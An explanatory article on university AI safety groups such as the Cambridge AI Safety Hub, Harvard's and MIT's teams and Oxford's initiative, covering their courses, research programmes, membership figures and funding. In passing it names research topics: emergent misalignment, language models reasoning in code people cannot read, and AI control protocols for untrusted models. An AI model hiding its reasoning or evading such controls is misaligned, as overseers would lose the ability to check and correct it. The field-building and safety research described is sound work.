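# The Cambridge AI Safety Hub and Other University AI Safety Groups

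## How university AI safety groups work and who pays for them

A university AI safety group is a student organisation that teaches its members about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence and helps some of them begin research or policy work on those risks. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH), in Cambridge, England, is one, and Harvard, MIT, Oxford and several dozen other universities have similar groups. Most run a similar sequence of courses and projects, and most depend on the same few funders, above all Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation called Open Philanthropy until late 2025.

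AI safety is research and policy work to prevent serious harm, above all catastrophe, from advanced AI systems. A central worry is that these systems will pursue goals their makers did not intend and that people will be unable to correct them. The field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that it had about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. A few dozen recruits a year make a visible difference to a field of that size, and its supporters look for them at universities because students are still choosing their careers. Supporters call this field-building, which is work that increases the number or quality of people in a field instead of doing its research directly.

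### How many groups there are

Many of the groups began inside clubs for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. In 2022 an organiser tried to list every university group with significant AI safety activities and found 16. Most were general effective altruism clubs that also ran an AI safety reading group. By November the organiser's estimate had risen to about 30. The Anchorage Daily News reported in July 2023 that AI safety groups had appeared on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe, though the same article also mentioned dozens of clubs supported by Open Philanthropy. In late 2024 *AI safety university organizing*, a guide that pools the opinions of organisers from 13 groups, put the number at about 70.

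The next count comes from Kairos, the nonprofit that took over most of the funding and mentoring of the groups in July 2025. In autumn 2025 its Pathfinder programme, which gives student organisers money and advice, had 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries. These counts cannot be compared to calculate a growth rate, because the 2022 list includes clubs with other main purposes and the Pathfinder figure leaves out any group without an organiser in that term's intake. The number of groups has clearly grown, but in July 2026 only 37 of the top 100 US universities had one, according to the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, a project that looks for founders at the rest.

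### The shared programme

The groups resemble one another because their organisers work from the same few documents. The oldest is the AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum, a reading list that Richard Ngo wrote in January 2021. Ngo was a governance researcher at OpenAI by 2022. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Cambridge's effective altruism group ran the course online for anyone who signed up, and nine university groups ran local versions in one term of 2022. The training organisation BlueDot Impact has since developed the curriculum further.

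Organisers also publish retrospectives at the end of a year, with attendance figures and advice. Kairos' *AI Safety Groups Resource Center* collects much of this practical knowledge, including articles adapted from the work of Nikola Jurković, an organiser at Harvard. *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support* (Covarrubias, 2023) had proposed the site, modelled on an existing one for effective altruism groups. The site lists opportunities in the order a newcomer would use them, from first reading to full-time job. Organisers call this sequence a funnel because fewer people remain at each stage.

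A group's work starts with outreach. In *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, Yixiong and Parv write that mailing lists aimed at particular majors and degree levels gave the best return on effort at Georgia Tech in Atlanta, ahead of campus screens and word of mouth. In *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, Lucy and Josh similarly found that department newsletters worked best at the University of British Columbia (UBC). Stalls at two club fairs there collected about 100 names, but took a long time and often missed the most promising students.

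Organisers agree less about how bluntly to advertise. In a 2024 poll of organisers, nine agreed that publicity should mention catastrophic risk explicitly, and almost nobody disagreed. Yet eight disagreed that outreach should be as truthful as possible even where that means sounding gloomy, while three or four agreed. Lucy and Josh had begun with a broad definition of AI safety that included bias and deepfakes, and found themselves at odds with members who mainly wanted to discuss those topics.

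The introductory fellowship comes next. It is a weekly discussion group with set readings and a facilitator, and it usually lasts six to eight weeks. The original format put four to six participants in a group and asked for two and a half hours of preparation before each 90-minute meeting. Many students did not do the reading, so organisers moved it into the meeting. Nine of the eleven people who voted on this change in 2024 supported it. AI Safety UCI, the group at the University of California, Irvine, advertised a typical fellowship in the newer format for spring 2026. It offered eight weekly sessions of 90 minutes to two hours, including reading time, with dinner and no homework.

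Some students then go on a retreat or workshop. Groups run their own, often for members only, and students can also attend central ones such as the Global Challenges Project, a series of three-day workshops with expenses paid. Lucy and Josh decided to found their group after attending one in May 2024. Kairos (2026), which has since taken over the series, considers short in-person workshops the best way it knows to move people who already understand the arguments into full-time work.

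The groups struggle most with technical training. They usually teach ARENA, a demanding course in the machine-learning engineering needed for safety research. At UBC, 15 students met for four hours on Thursday evenings for seven weeks, after a day of lectures, and got halfway through the first chapter. Organisers in the 2024 poll were divided on whether student groups should attempt such courses at all, though most who voted preferred a few long sessions to many short ones.

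The next step is mentored research, which is limited mainly by the supply of mentors. For a long time, Georgia Tech had no professors actively interested in the subject. In 2025 the group's organisers there were trying out faculty as mentors and experienced students as research managers, and they had six projects under way that summer. The 2024 guide recommends sending members to outside programmes, including SPAR, which pairs beginners with experienced researchers for three months of part-time remote work and offered over 130 projects in spring 2026. CAISH's own research programme, MARS, is another. Places are scarce, and applications to SPAR rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months of 2026.

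The last step before a job is often a full-time research fellowship. MATS, one of the best known, paid $5,000 a month in its ten-week autumn 2026 round and also covered housing, meals and travel. By this point the student group has little influence on the outcome beyond having directed the student toward this path, so its contribution is hard to measure.

### One funnel in numbers

In 2024–25, Georgia Tech's group received over 160 applications for its introductory fellowship and ran 16 cohorts of six to eight students, so it had between 96 and 128 fellows. Roughly 60% to 80% of applicants therefore became fellows, while nine of the eleven organisers in the 2024 poll wanted to accept fewer than half.

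Yixiong and Parv estimate that under 20% of fellows become engaged members. If the estimate holds for that year's intake, the fellowship produced at most 19 engaged members with small cohorts (96 fellows) and at most 25 with full ones (128 fellows). They also estimate that over 90% of the group's current organisers and engaged members are former fellows.

The two percentages are compatible because the first is a share of all fellows and the second is a share of the people who are active now. Suppose each cohort had seven students, for a total of 112 fellows, and 20 of them stayed and were joined by two members who had not been fellows. Twenty out of 112 is 18%, while 20 out of 22 is 91%. (The real membership also includes fellows from earlier years, so the total may be larger than 22.) Yixiong and Parv use machine learning terms to describe the fellowship as having "high recall and low precision",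 meaning that nearly everyone who becomes active has gone through it, but many fellows do not become active.

The 90% figure does not measure how much the fellowship increases students' commitment, because some may have arrived already determined to work on AI safety. Those students would have had good reason to take the course anyway, since fellows can apply for the group's research programmes after six weeks and the organisers look for new colleagues among promising graduates.

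UBC's first year suggests the same. The group received 58 applications for its first technical course and accepted 32. Participants anonymously rated, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The average rose from 3.41 after the first session (22 replies) to 3.69 after the last (16 replies), while the median stayed at 3.5. Because fewer people answered the second time, the whole rise could be due to the least interested participants leaving. Lucy and Josh know of about seven former participants who now work in AI safety. They think the group played a part in at least some of those decisions, but Josh had expected more. The hope had been that a strong argument would redirect many students because they give so little thought to their careers.

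Results can vary a lot from year to year. *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* (Khire, yix and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Georgia Tech group placed more than 15 members in AI safety roles in the following year, which it describes as an outlier.

### Who pays

Open Philanthropy launched its University Organizer Fellowship in 2022 to pay student group organizers and cover their groups' costs. It replaced a narrower programme at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that supports effective altruism clubs. Bergal, who explained Open Philanthropy's reasoning, thought groups focused directly on dangerous technologies could also be highly effective, so the fellowship was open to them.

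The Anchorage Daily News reported in 2023 that undergraduate leaders received as much as $80,000 a year, plus up to $100,000 for group expenses. In Open Philanthropy's early terms, $45,000 to $80,000 was the US range for an undergraduate who organised full time, and part-timers received a proportionate share. Open Philanthropy explained in a later version that most grants went to people working 15 hours a week or less. For 15 hours of a 40-hour week, the top rate comes to $30,000 over a full year. Expenses commonly ran from $2,000 to $40,000, so a budget of $100,000 must have been unusual.

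According to Open Philanthropy (2024), the fellowship granted about $5.9 million from 2022 to April 2024, spread across roughly a hundred universities and a few city groups. An even split would have given each about $50,000 over the whole period. The total includes grants for effective altruism groups, so AI safety groups received only part of it.

Rose (2024) announced in December, in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*, that Open Philanthropy would stop accepting new applications for undergraduate organisers' stipends at the end of the year. It would still pay graduate organisers and group expenses. The decision was close. In Open Philanthropy's surveys, stipends had raised organisers' motivation and hours substantively but not enormously, and a few organisers could not have done the work without one. But organisers also reported that other students often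 took a mildly to moderately negative view of the payments, and some organisers were reluctant to mention them. Rose did not want students who already had to explain unconventional ideas to have to defend their pay as well.

Some readers disagreed in the comments. Habryka, of the nonprofit Lightcone, thought it was a mistake to make less cost-effective grants to look frugal, particularly for clubs that teach cost-effectiveness. Another reader, Jason, wanted an exception for students in financial need, since unpaid organising favours those whose families can support them. Jason's objection seems harder to answer, because organising a group is a recognised way into paid work in the field.

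The usual range for expenses had also fallen by 2025, when Open Philanthropy described requests of $2,000 to $10,000 a year as common. Stipends for graduate students in the United States were $25 to $32 an hour.

In July 2025 Open Philanthropy closed the programme and passed most AI safety groups to Kairos. Kairos had grown out of CEA, where Covarrubias had planned a mentoring scheme for AI safety organisers in 2023. Covarrubias and Topaz launched the nonprofit in October 2024 to house that scheme and SPAR (*Introducing Kairos*, 2024). Open Philanthropy's main reasons for the handover were that it generally wanted to move small-grant programmes elsewhere when it could, and that it thought organisers benefited from more active support than its own staff had provided. It said its view of the groups' value had not changed. In *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, Covarrubias and Topaz (2025)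 also promised easier access to money, with funding and mentoring now in a single programme.

Under Pathfinder, a new group starts with $500. A mentor, usually someone who has run a group for at least a year, then helps its organisers draft a budget, and Kairos bases longer-term funding on that budget. According to Kairos' *Pathfinder Fellowship*, the mentor and organisers speak weekly for the first three weeks, then about once every month or two. Experienced organisers can skip the mentoring and apply only for funding.

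Most student groups are not legal entities, which makes it awkward to give them money. Recognition as an official university club does not change this, according to Kairos' application form, *Apply for a Pathfinder Support Grant*. Pathfinder therefore uses a fiscal sponsor, a legal entity that holds and spends money on a group's behalf. The sponsor is the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit, and organisers receive a payment card with a spending cap. Groups with their own legal entity receive a grant instead. Previously, money for expenses went into an organiser's own bank account, which could raise tax questions.

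When it took over, Kairos said it would fund groups at about the same level as before and keep a broadly similar standard for admission. The basic terms were still in place for the autumn 2026 round, which began on 7 August. *Pathfinder Fellowship 2026 for Students* (Ogar, 2026) lists group expenses for all and stipends for graduate students only. But Pathfinder has grown from 15 organisers a semester to over 100, and in 2026 Kairos raised $50 million for two years from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. That money covers all of Kairos's programmes, including SPAR, workshops and a new incubator, so the total doesn't show how much student groups receive. Coefficient Giving does, however, still indirectly fund most of their budgets. Kairos plans to use part of the money for a dedicated groups team, for regional organisers who each serve several universities, and for starting groups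 at top universities that have none.

The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which Kairos funds, had already begun on that last task. Chin and Rodskog (2026) announced it in July in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*. Both had founded groups themselves, and they argue that Pathfinder helps founders only once they have come forward, while many capable students never consider founding a group or are put off because a founder has to give up a lot of time and become the AI safety person on campus, usually alone. The initiative asks for referrals, approaches likely students, advises them, and may supply experienced organisers to do some of the early work.

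Its list of 36 priority institutions suggests a second difficulty, which is that new founders at some of these universities may be replacing groups that have already disappeared. New York University is on the list, although the Anchorage Daily News named it in 2023 as one of the campuses with a group. Open Philanthropy supported organisers at nine others, including Duke, Vanderbilt and the University of Pennsylvania, between 2022 and 2024, though some of those nine may only ever have had an effective altruism club. Student organisers graduate, often within a year or two of starting, and the 2024 guide lists succession as a significant challenge for the groups.

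## The Cambridge AI Safety Hub

CAISH started in September 2022 and had to find a new organiser within a year. Hannah Erlebach was its only full-time organiser until summer 2023. In that time, according to Erlebach (2023), it ran introductory reading groups, a research programme of supervised group projects and two machine learning bootcamps. Erlebach then advertised for a person or team to take over that September. Applicants had to apply to Open Philanthropy's University Organizer Fellowship for their own pay, and Erlebach hoped for decisions by early August. If the funder had rejected everyone, CAISH would have had a few weeks to find someone else.

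By early 2025 the Cambridge AI Safety Hub had the equivalent of two full-time staff and wanted a third. Its *CAISH Full-Time Leadership* (2025) offered £45,000 to £56,000 a year, visa sponsorship and a contract until August that was very likely to be renewed for the next academic year. In *Apply What I Love About AI Safety Fieldbuilding at Cambridge*, Harrison (2025) recommended the job after about six months as co-director. Harrison argued that organisers often shape the field more than individual researchers do, for instance by choosing which researchers become mentors.

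It is unclear who leads CAISH now. Harrison is the most recent leader named in its recruitment notices. The July 2025 advert for a programme manager and the 2026 invitations to MARS, its research programme, do not mention a director.

### Meridian

The new recruit's employer would have been Meridian Impact CIC, a community interest company, which is a type of British company that must serve the community. Companies House's *Company Overview for MERIDIAN IMPACT CIC* shows that the company dates from September 2021 and was called Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC until 8 May 2024. CAISH's staff therefore work for the renamed effective altruism company. The name Meridian was in use before the change, since CAISH's members had a shared workspace called the Meridian Office in 2023.

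In the July 2025 advert, Cambridge AI Safety Hub (2025) described itself as "housed under Meridian Cambridge". The programme manager would work in the same building as more than 100 researchers, technologists and founders concerned with AI safety, biosecurity and related problems. Meridian's *Director of Finance & Operations*, an advert from about the same time, gave the number as more than 200, so both figures are probably rough.

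Besides renting out desks, Meridian manages funding. Its finance director was to look after about £4 million from government bodies, research councils and philanthropic organisations, and to manage fiscal sponsorship arrangements. The EA Opportunities Board (2025), a listing site for jobs connected with effective altruism, later put the figure at £4 million a year. Good Ventures' *Grants Database*, which covers the foundation behind much of Open Philanthropy's giving, lists two research grants to Meridian in June 2025. One was $396,000 for work on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave more broadly. The other was $244,614 for work on preventing language models from reasoning in a code that people cannot read.

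In 2026 Meridian was an active company limited by guarantee, so it had no shareholders. CorpSignals' *Meridian Impact Cic*, a summary of its filings, lists ten employees and six directors, three of whom joined in May 2026. CAISH appears to be a team within Meridian rather than a separate legal entity. It has an entry on the Cambridge Students' Union website, as a student society would, but unlike most student groups, it has an employer that can sponsor visas.

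### Courses and membership

CAISH's first introductory courses were reading groups on the AI Safety Fundamentals curriculum. By autumn 2025, Meridian's events calendar also included a course called Language Models and Intelligent Agentic Systems, held in a lecture room in the university's Engineering Department.

The six-week Fast Track is more selective than the usual introductory fellowship. Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *AI Safety & Strategy Fast Track* describes the early 2025 version, which was open to students and professionals without a background in AI. Participants first attended one to three introductory workshops and completed assignments. Those whose assignments were satisfactory could then choose from workshops and lectures on either technical work or policy, and had to attend at least four to finish. Topics included how to reverse-engineer a neural network and whether sanctions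 on the semiconductor industry make an AI race between major powers better or worse.

The Fast Track took three to five hours a week, or 18 to 30 hours in all, compared with 12 to 16 for the fellowship at Irvine. The more important difference is that CAISH narrowed the group partway through, using the first workshops to decide who would get the scarcer teaching instead of waiting until the end to see who stayed engaged. All sessions were in person, and CAISH expected nearly everyone to live in Cambridge or London already.

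People can then apply to become members. Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *Membership Application* asks for good knowledge of AI safety, which applicants can show by having finished the introductory fellowship. Members read and discuss papers with visiting researchers, who have included David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. They also get priority for office desks, a winter weekend of research discussion and places on CAISH's other programmes. Newcomers can come to a weekly social, which Meridian's *Cambridge AI Safety Hub* advertises to students, researchers and professionals.

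### MARS

In MARS, small teams work on a research project under an experienced mentor. CAISH's members get priority consideration, but they compete with applicants from much further away. The fifth round, MARS V, ran from July to October 2026 and had more than 20 projects. According to the EA Opportunities Board (2026), teams had two to four people, and the mentors came from organisations including Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the think tank RAND and Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory. Each team also had a research manager.

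Applicants filled in a general form by 3 May, and CAISH moved strong candidates to a second stage as their forms came in. For the previous round, Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *MARS 4.0 Participant Application* (2025) described this stage as including a possible recorded interview and separate applications to individual mentors, each taking up to two hours. Mentors choose their own teams, and Cambridge AI Safety Hub's call for mentors (2025) encouraged them to withdraw if they found nobody they wanted to work with.

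According to *MARS V* (2026), an events listing from Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker, participants did two to four weeks of preparation, spent one week together in July, and then worked remotely for eight to ten weeks at 8 to 15 hours a week or more. The remote part therefore took from 64 hours to about 150 or more, compared with about 400 for a ten-week full-time fellowship such as MATS at 40 hours a week. MARS is short enough to fit around a degree or a job, but a team has to start with a well-defined question to finish anything.

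The projects offered in 2026 were narrow and often advanced. One was about whether language models can predict facts about their own internal workings, such as which layer one of their neurons is in. Another, with James Lucassen of Redwood Research, was about AI control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to cause harm. That team would build and test procedures for handing a task from an untrusted model to a trusted one.

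MARS does not pay its participants. CAISH covered their travel, accommodation and meals for the week in July, and gave each team a computing budget of at least $2,000. Technical teams also received subscriptions to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Under the 2025 terms, mentors earned $30 an hour. CAISH expected them to work about ten hours in the opening week and attend a weekly meeting after that. If each meeting took an hour, a mentor would have earned around $600 over the summer, so researchers from leading laboratories probably don't take part for the money.

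The format has barely changed since the start of 2025. The January to April round that year, described in Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *MARS 2.0*, already offered a week in Cambridge followed by about three months of part-time remote work. Where participants come from has changed. MARS 2.0 was mainly for people in the United Kingdom, particularly around Cambridge, Oxford and London, and gave participants £100 towards travel. People abroad could apply if they were able to meet during British or European hours. The third round began in July 2025 and the fourth that December, and by the fifth CAISH was paying for flights from the United States. The name had also changed, from Mentorship for Alignment Research Students to Mentorship for Alignment Researchers. A sixth round was due in December 2026.

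### Is CAISH a student group?

In April 2026 the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) wrote to university departments on both sides of the Atlantic. Its *Invitation to apply for the Mentorship for Alignment Researchers* (2026) went to computer science students at Purdue University in Indiana and offered to cover airfare and visa costs. CAISH sent almost the same text to computer science students at the University of South Carolina. In its invitation to economics students at Columbia University in New York, it kept the opening but replaced the projects with ones closer to economics.

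Mathematicians at Oxford got a version of the invitation with category theory and linear algebra. In it, Cambridge AI Safety Hub (2026) joked about the "Cambridge" in its name and said the July week would be in Oxford. In the Purdue invitation, CAISH gave Cambridge as the location. It may have used both cities, since there were two possible weeks, 13 to 19 July and 20 to 26 July, but neither invitation listed two venues.

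More than 20 teams of two to four people would have had at least 42 participants if every project went ahead, and 21 teams of four would have had 84. CAISH does not appear to reserve any of these places for Cambridge students. Harrison wrote that its programmes were for "both Cambridge students and global talent".

"Student group" describes only part of CAISH. Its introductory courses, the Fast Track and the socials bring in newcomers from nearby, as any university group does. MARS is more like SPAR, the remote programme that Kairos runs. CAISH itself compared the two in 2025 and named MARS's week in person as the main difference. A good paper by a MARS student from Purdue reflects well on MARS, but it isn't evidence that CAISH has interested anyone in Cambridge in AI safety. The student may already have been introduced to the field before MARS, perhaps by a group at home.

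### Visiting researchers

The last stage is for people who want to do research full time. In April 2025 Meridian and CAISH brought about 30 researchers to Cambridge for a week to form teams and write grant proposals. The week was meant for graduates of programmes such as MATS and MARS who knew the field but had no funded project (Meridian, 2025). Participants spent two days meeting possible collaborators, chose a team and a topic by the third, and finished a proposal by the seventh. They were working towards the deadline of a $40 million call for research proposals from Open Philanthropy, which was also paying Meridian's running costs.

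Ryan, an organiser at MATS, doubted that this would help most MATS graduates. On average, 81% of graduates who applied for independent research funding already got it, or an equivalent contract with an AI laboratory. In Ryan's experience, graduates worried more about passing coding tests and publishing at good conferences, and a week of grant-writing would help with neither. Ryan also asked who would mentor the successful applicants and where they would work. Meridian replied that it had put the week together quickly as an experiment, and that others had told it they wanted help with proposals. It also said it had spare desks in Cambridge and was planning longer-term mentoring.

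The programme has since moved in the direction Ryan favoured. Meridian's *Visiting Researcher* offered stays of 3 to 12 months from spring 2026, with office space, regular meetings with a research manager and help towards publication. The EA Opportunities Board's *Visiting Researcher* recommends a separate Research Accelerator Week to people who need both money and collaborators, and this event seems to have taken over the programme's original purpose. Meridian's two research grants of June 2025 may have begun as proposals written during the first week, since the timing fits, but Good Ventures' database records only their subjects and amounts.

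### Results

CAISH lists where its teams' work has appeared but doesn't say how many papers they have published. Before the January 2025 round, it mentioned preprints and EMNLP, a conference on language processing. By the summer round, the list had grown to EMNLP, NeurIPS and ICML (the two largest machine learning conferences), and ControlConf, a meeting on AI control. As few as four papers could account for that list. CAISH also doesn't separate papers at the main conferences from workshop papers, which are usually easier to get accepted. Teams in 2026 could aim for a post on the online forum LessWrong instead of a paper, so a round could produce few publications even if every team met its goal.

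It is just as hard to tell how many people apply or what they do later. CAISH's announcements for MARS give no totals for applicants, participants or people who finished. The Fast Track and membership pages name employers of former participants and members, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Safety Institute, but give no numbers. Some of those people may already have been in the field, since Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *Mission* includes full-time researchers at the university among the members. The groups at Georgia Tech and UBC did publish figures for applicants and participants.

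### Grants

Open Philanthropy has paid for much of this, though its record of the main grant appears to contain a mistake. *Cambridge AI Safety Hub — Operating Costs*, which it updated in May 2025, lists the grant as £298,384, or about $589,903. That implies an exchange rate of almost $1.98 to the pound, which the pound has not reached since 2008. Before the update, the page listed the grant as £164,884, or $209,765, at a normal rate of about $1.27.

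The sum in pounds rose by exactly £133,500, but the sum in dollars rose by $380,138, which is the value of the whole £298,384 at $1.274 to the pound. Most likely, Open Philanthropy added £133,500 to the original grant, converted the new total into dollars, and then mistakenly added the old dollar figure. In that case CAISH received £298,384, worth about $380,000. Alternatively, £298,384 may have been a second award, which would make the dollar figure correct and the total £463,268. The lower total is more plausible because otherwise the round increase of £133,500 would be a coincidence.

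The £298,384 grant covers events, programmes, fellowships, retreats and salaries. At the pay CAISH offered in early 2025, three full-time staff would cost £135,000 to £168,000 a year before the employer's taxes, so the grant would last about two years if it paid only for their salaries. Computing budgets for 21 MARS teams add at least $42,000 a round, which is several times what a student group commonly requests for a year's expenses.

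CAISH also benefits from money that goes to Meridian. Open Philanthropy's *Meridian — Operating Costs* (2024) records a grant of £717,807 over three years for the office, staff and events, or about £239,000 a year. The research programme may have come from Cambridge AI Safety Labs, which was to pair students with experienced supervisors for several weeks. Open Philanthropy had earlier given Cambridge Effective Altruism £21,200 for the Labs.

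## The groups at Harvard, MIT and Oxford

Harvard and MIT are both in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and their AI safety groups began as one reading group. Xander Davies, a Harvard undergraduate, started the Harvard AI Safety Team in spring 2022. Davies told The Harvard Crimson that the team was an attempt to create the intellectual community Davies had lacked as a newcomer to the subject.

Nearly everyone the organisers invited joined. Likely members were easy to find, because Harvard students had just spent a semester running dinners and reading groups on threats to human survival and handing out copies of *The Precipice*, a book about such threats. About 15 students from the two universities met on Monday evenings for dinner, silent reading and a discussion. The group wanted only people considering a career in alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals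 their makers intend.

### Autumn 2022

Within three months that autumn, the reading group became two organisations, the Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment (MAIA). In their retrospective, *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, the organisers reported over 230 applicants for the introductory fellowship. About 130 enrolled in 13 weekly groups, and about 60 were still attending when the organisers wrote. Two small policy groups kept 14 of their 15 participants.

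Fewer people became members than enrolled in the course. By the following March, the Harvard group had 35 students from both universities, according to The Harvard Crimson, about 20 more than before the expansion. That increase equals about 15% of the 130 people who enrolled, close to Georgia Tech's estimate that under 20% of fellows become engaged members. The comparison is rough because the increase leaves out anyone who joined only the MIT group and may include students who never took the course.

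The organisers thought their advertising had worked well. They presented alignment mainly as an interesting technical problem and put less weight on its ethical importance. They advertised on the mailing lists and Slack channels of advanced computer science and mathematics courses, and asked well-connected students to message their friends.

They also credited the teaching. All but one of the facilitators had done research on the topic of their group, and most were PhD students. The organisers stretched Ngo's curriculum from seven meetings of 90 minutes to ten of two hours, which nearly doubled the meeting time but let participants do all the reading in the meetings. If a reading went badly with the groups that met early in the week, the organisers tried to replace it before the others met.

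More than a dozen organisers each spent over ten hours a week on this, together the equivalent of at least three full-time jobs, and several worked on it nearly full time. They acknowledged that smaller groups would not have that capacity.

MIT's programmes lost significantly more participants than Harvard's. The organisers suggested this was because MAIA had no office, started later in the term and attracted fewer groups of friends, or because MIT students disliked the reading-group format. Harvard's group held almost all its meetings in its own office, while MAIA's moved between classrooms. The two groups differed in so many other ways that it is impossible to tell how much the office mattered. The organisers planned to open an MIT office in February 2023.

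The organisers also regretted spending so much time on beginners. MAIA held no advanced meetings for committed students until late in the term. A research programme paired 20 students with mentors but started only in late October, so most of the students did little research. In the introductory course, many participants liked interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, best, but it came in weeks seven and eight, after many people had dropped out.

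### Harvard and MIT since then

The Harvard group is now called the AI Safety Student Team (AISST). According to its *AISST Membership Application*, it had around 95 members in 2025 from Harvard College and the graduate schools, including those for law, business and government. Applicants should normally have finished one of the group's two introductory courses. Members can use the office at any hour and attend weekly discussions of research and policy.

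Both courses run for eight weeks, with one two-hour meeting a week and a free meal. The AI Safety Student Team's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* requires some knowledge of machine learning, while the team's *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship* is also meant for students of law, public policy and political science. Each has had over 100 applicants and accepted about half, which makes them more selective than Georgia Tech's. These numbers may be old, because the list of past rounds on the technical course's page stops at autumn 2023, even though the group updated the page for spring 2026.

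MIT AI Alignment looks larger than Harvard's group. In 2026 it reported over 300 active members, more than 1,300 people in its Slack workspace, and 43 papers by members and alumni. It does not explain whom it counts as active, so the 300 may not be comparable with Harvard's 95.

MAIA's introductory course requires no background in AI. According to MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved*, sections of about ten people meet weekly with two facilitators, and anyone can apply, though MIT students get preference. MAIA directs students interested in policy to Harvard's course. Full membership is open to independent researchers and students from other universities, but only in the Boston area because, MAIA says, it cannot properly support people further away.

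In 2022, the organisers of MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) began their description of the group with the technical problem. *About MAIA* now introduces it as "an MIT club for people worried about human extinction due to AI". MAIA has a student board, and the physicist Max Tegmark is its faculty adviser.

Harvard's group, the AI Safety Student Team (AISST), has published more detail about its members' research. *AISST's 2024 Summer in Research* (2024) counts over 24 papers and governance works since 1 June that year. Rowan Wang, an undergraduate, contributed to a method that interrupts a language model when its internal activity indicates harmful output. Carson Ezell, another undergraduate, was a first author of a paper arguing that auditors cannot judge an AI system properly if they see only its inputs and outputs. The group's two student leaders surveyed 326 Harvard undergraduates and found that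 40% thought the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The account also covers work by postdoctoral researchers, including three papers on MRI scans.

Davies later moved to the UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute. According to the MATS page *Xander Davies*, he leads a team there that attacks the safeguards of advanced AI systems to find their weaknesses.

### The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative

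In December 2022 Davies, Kuhan Jeyapragasan, Trevor Levin and a fourth founder announced the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), a Massachusetts nonprofit meant to support local students who wanted careers in AI safety. CBAI is the fiscal sponsor of AISST and MAIA and offers them administrative support. Grantable's *Fiscal Sponsorship Program*, an entry in a funding directory, calls this "Model A" sponsorship, in which a project is legally part of its sponsor. MAIA is therefore an officially recognised MIT club, but an outside organisation manages its finances.

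CBAI's first field-building grant from Open Philanthropy was $387,741 for outreach and teaching, including support for the two groups. Open Philanthropy also gave it $151,678 to lease the Harvard office. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2023) records $550,000 for the Harvard group in November 2023, and Good Ventures lists $612,470 for MAIA's running costs and office that December. The largest grant was $1.17 million in October 2024 for the running costs of both groups (Good Ventures, *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*, 2024).

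The last two grants of 2023 total $1,162,470, so the 2024 grant looks like a renewal of both at almost the same level. If each round covered one year, each group had about $580,000 a year, but probably spent less. According to Grantable's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative Inc*, which summarises CBAI's tax filings, CBAI spent $1.11 million on all its activities in 2024 and ended the year with assets of $1.36 million.

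The five grants total about $2.87 million. CBAI had received $1.7 million of that by the end of 2023, equal to more than a quarter of what the University Organizer Fellowship had granted across roughly a hundred universities by April 2024. Harvard and MIT are therefore poor examples of what a typical student group can do.

Some of the people running CBAI came from the student groups. Ezell became its treasurer in June 2024, working five hours a week, while still an undergraduate. Jeyapragasan and Levin, who had organised the groups' two retreats in autumn 2022, were its president and secretary.

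Those retreats drew 85 people in total, and several participants at each said they had become significantly more likely to pursue a career in AI safety. CBAI now runs weekends like these five times a year in Essex, Massachusetts. Each has about 40 participants and ten guests, according to its 2026 job advert, *Workshops and Events Lead*. The person hired would work with both student groups to choose participants and increase the number of weekends to eight, raising the number of places from about 200 a year to 320.

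CBAI also runs its own programmes, including CAMBRIA, a bootcamp it holds with MAIA outside term that follows the ARENA curriculum. Its full-time research fellowship had up to 15 places in spring 2026, according to CBAI's *Apply now CBAI Spring Research Fellowship in AI Safety*. The summer round offered $10,000 for nine weeks and free housing for fellows from outside the area, according to *Summer Research Fellowship, AI Safety (Summer 2026)*. The monthly rate is about the same as at MATS.

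### Oxford

Oxford's first AI safety group started in January 2022 as part of OxAI, a general AI society. Its founders thought this worked better than starting inside an effective altruism club, because it gave them a much larger technical audience. Each of the group's nine speaker events drew between 24 and 73 people, and 65 people signed up for its AGI Safety Fundamentals course. By that summer, at least two people who had never heard of AI safety or effective altruism before the spring events were attending a machine learning bootcamp run by Redwood Research.

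The founders were also pleased with their "Labs", in which students worked on research projects under an expert who gave about an hour a week. If that is enough, AI safety can train many more students despite its shortage of mentors. A Harvard organiser, answering a question about the 2022 retrospective, also thought an hour a week was plenty, but advised groups without experienced mentors to teach machine learning skills instead. The organiser thought that students would probably learn little from projects they had devised themselves, and that bad supervision might put them off AI safety altogether.

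The Oxford group's founders later added a note to their account saying that they no longer endorsed parts of it and that their objectives and thinking had changed significantly. They also made the longer document behind it private. They had already begun to reconsider their original aim of getting more and better technical people into safety research. The note does not affect the attendance figures, but it is unclear whether the founders would still recommend Labs.

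A student who later led the group for a year gives a less cheerful account in *Mistakes I made running an AI safety student group*. The leader kept the previous year's plan without much thought, tried to appeal to everyone from philosophers to engineers, and felt overstretched throughout. Talks took more effort to organise than they were worth, since the most engaged members were happy with socials alone. The founders had also noticed that much of the value of their talks came from the socials afterwards.

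In summer 2024 the safety team left OxAI and became the independent Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI). OAISI's *About Us* says the group's role is to support people in Oxford who already work on AI safety and to introduce newcomers, mainly Oxford students, to the field.

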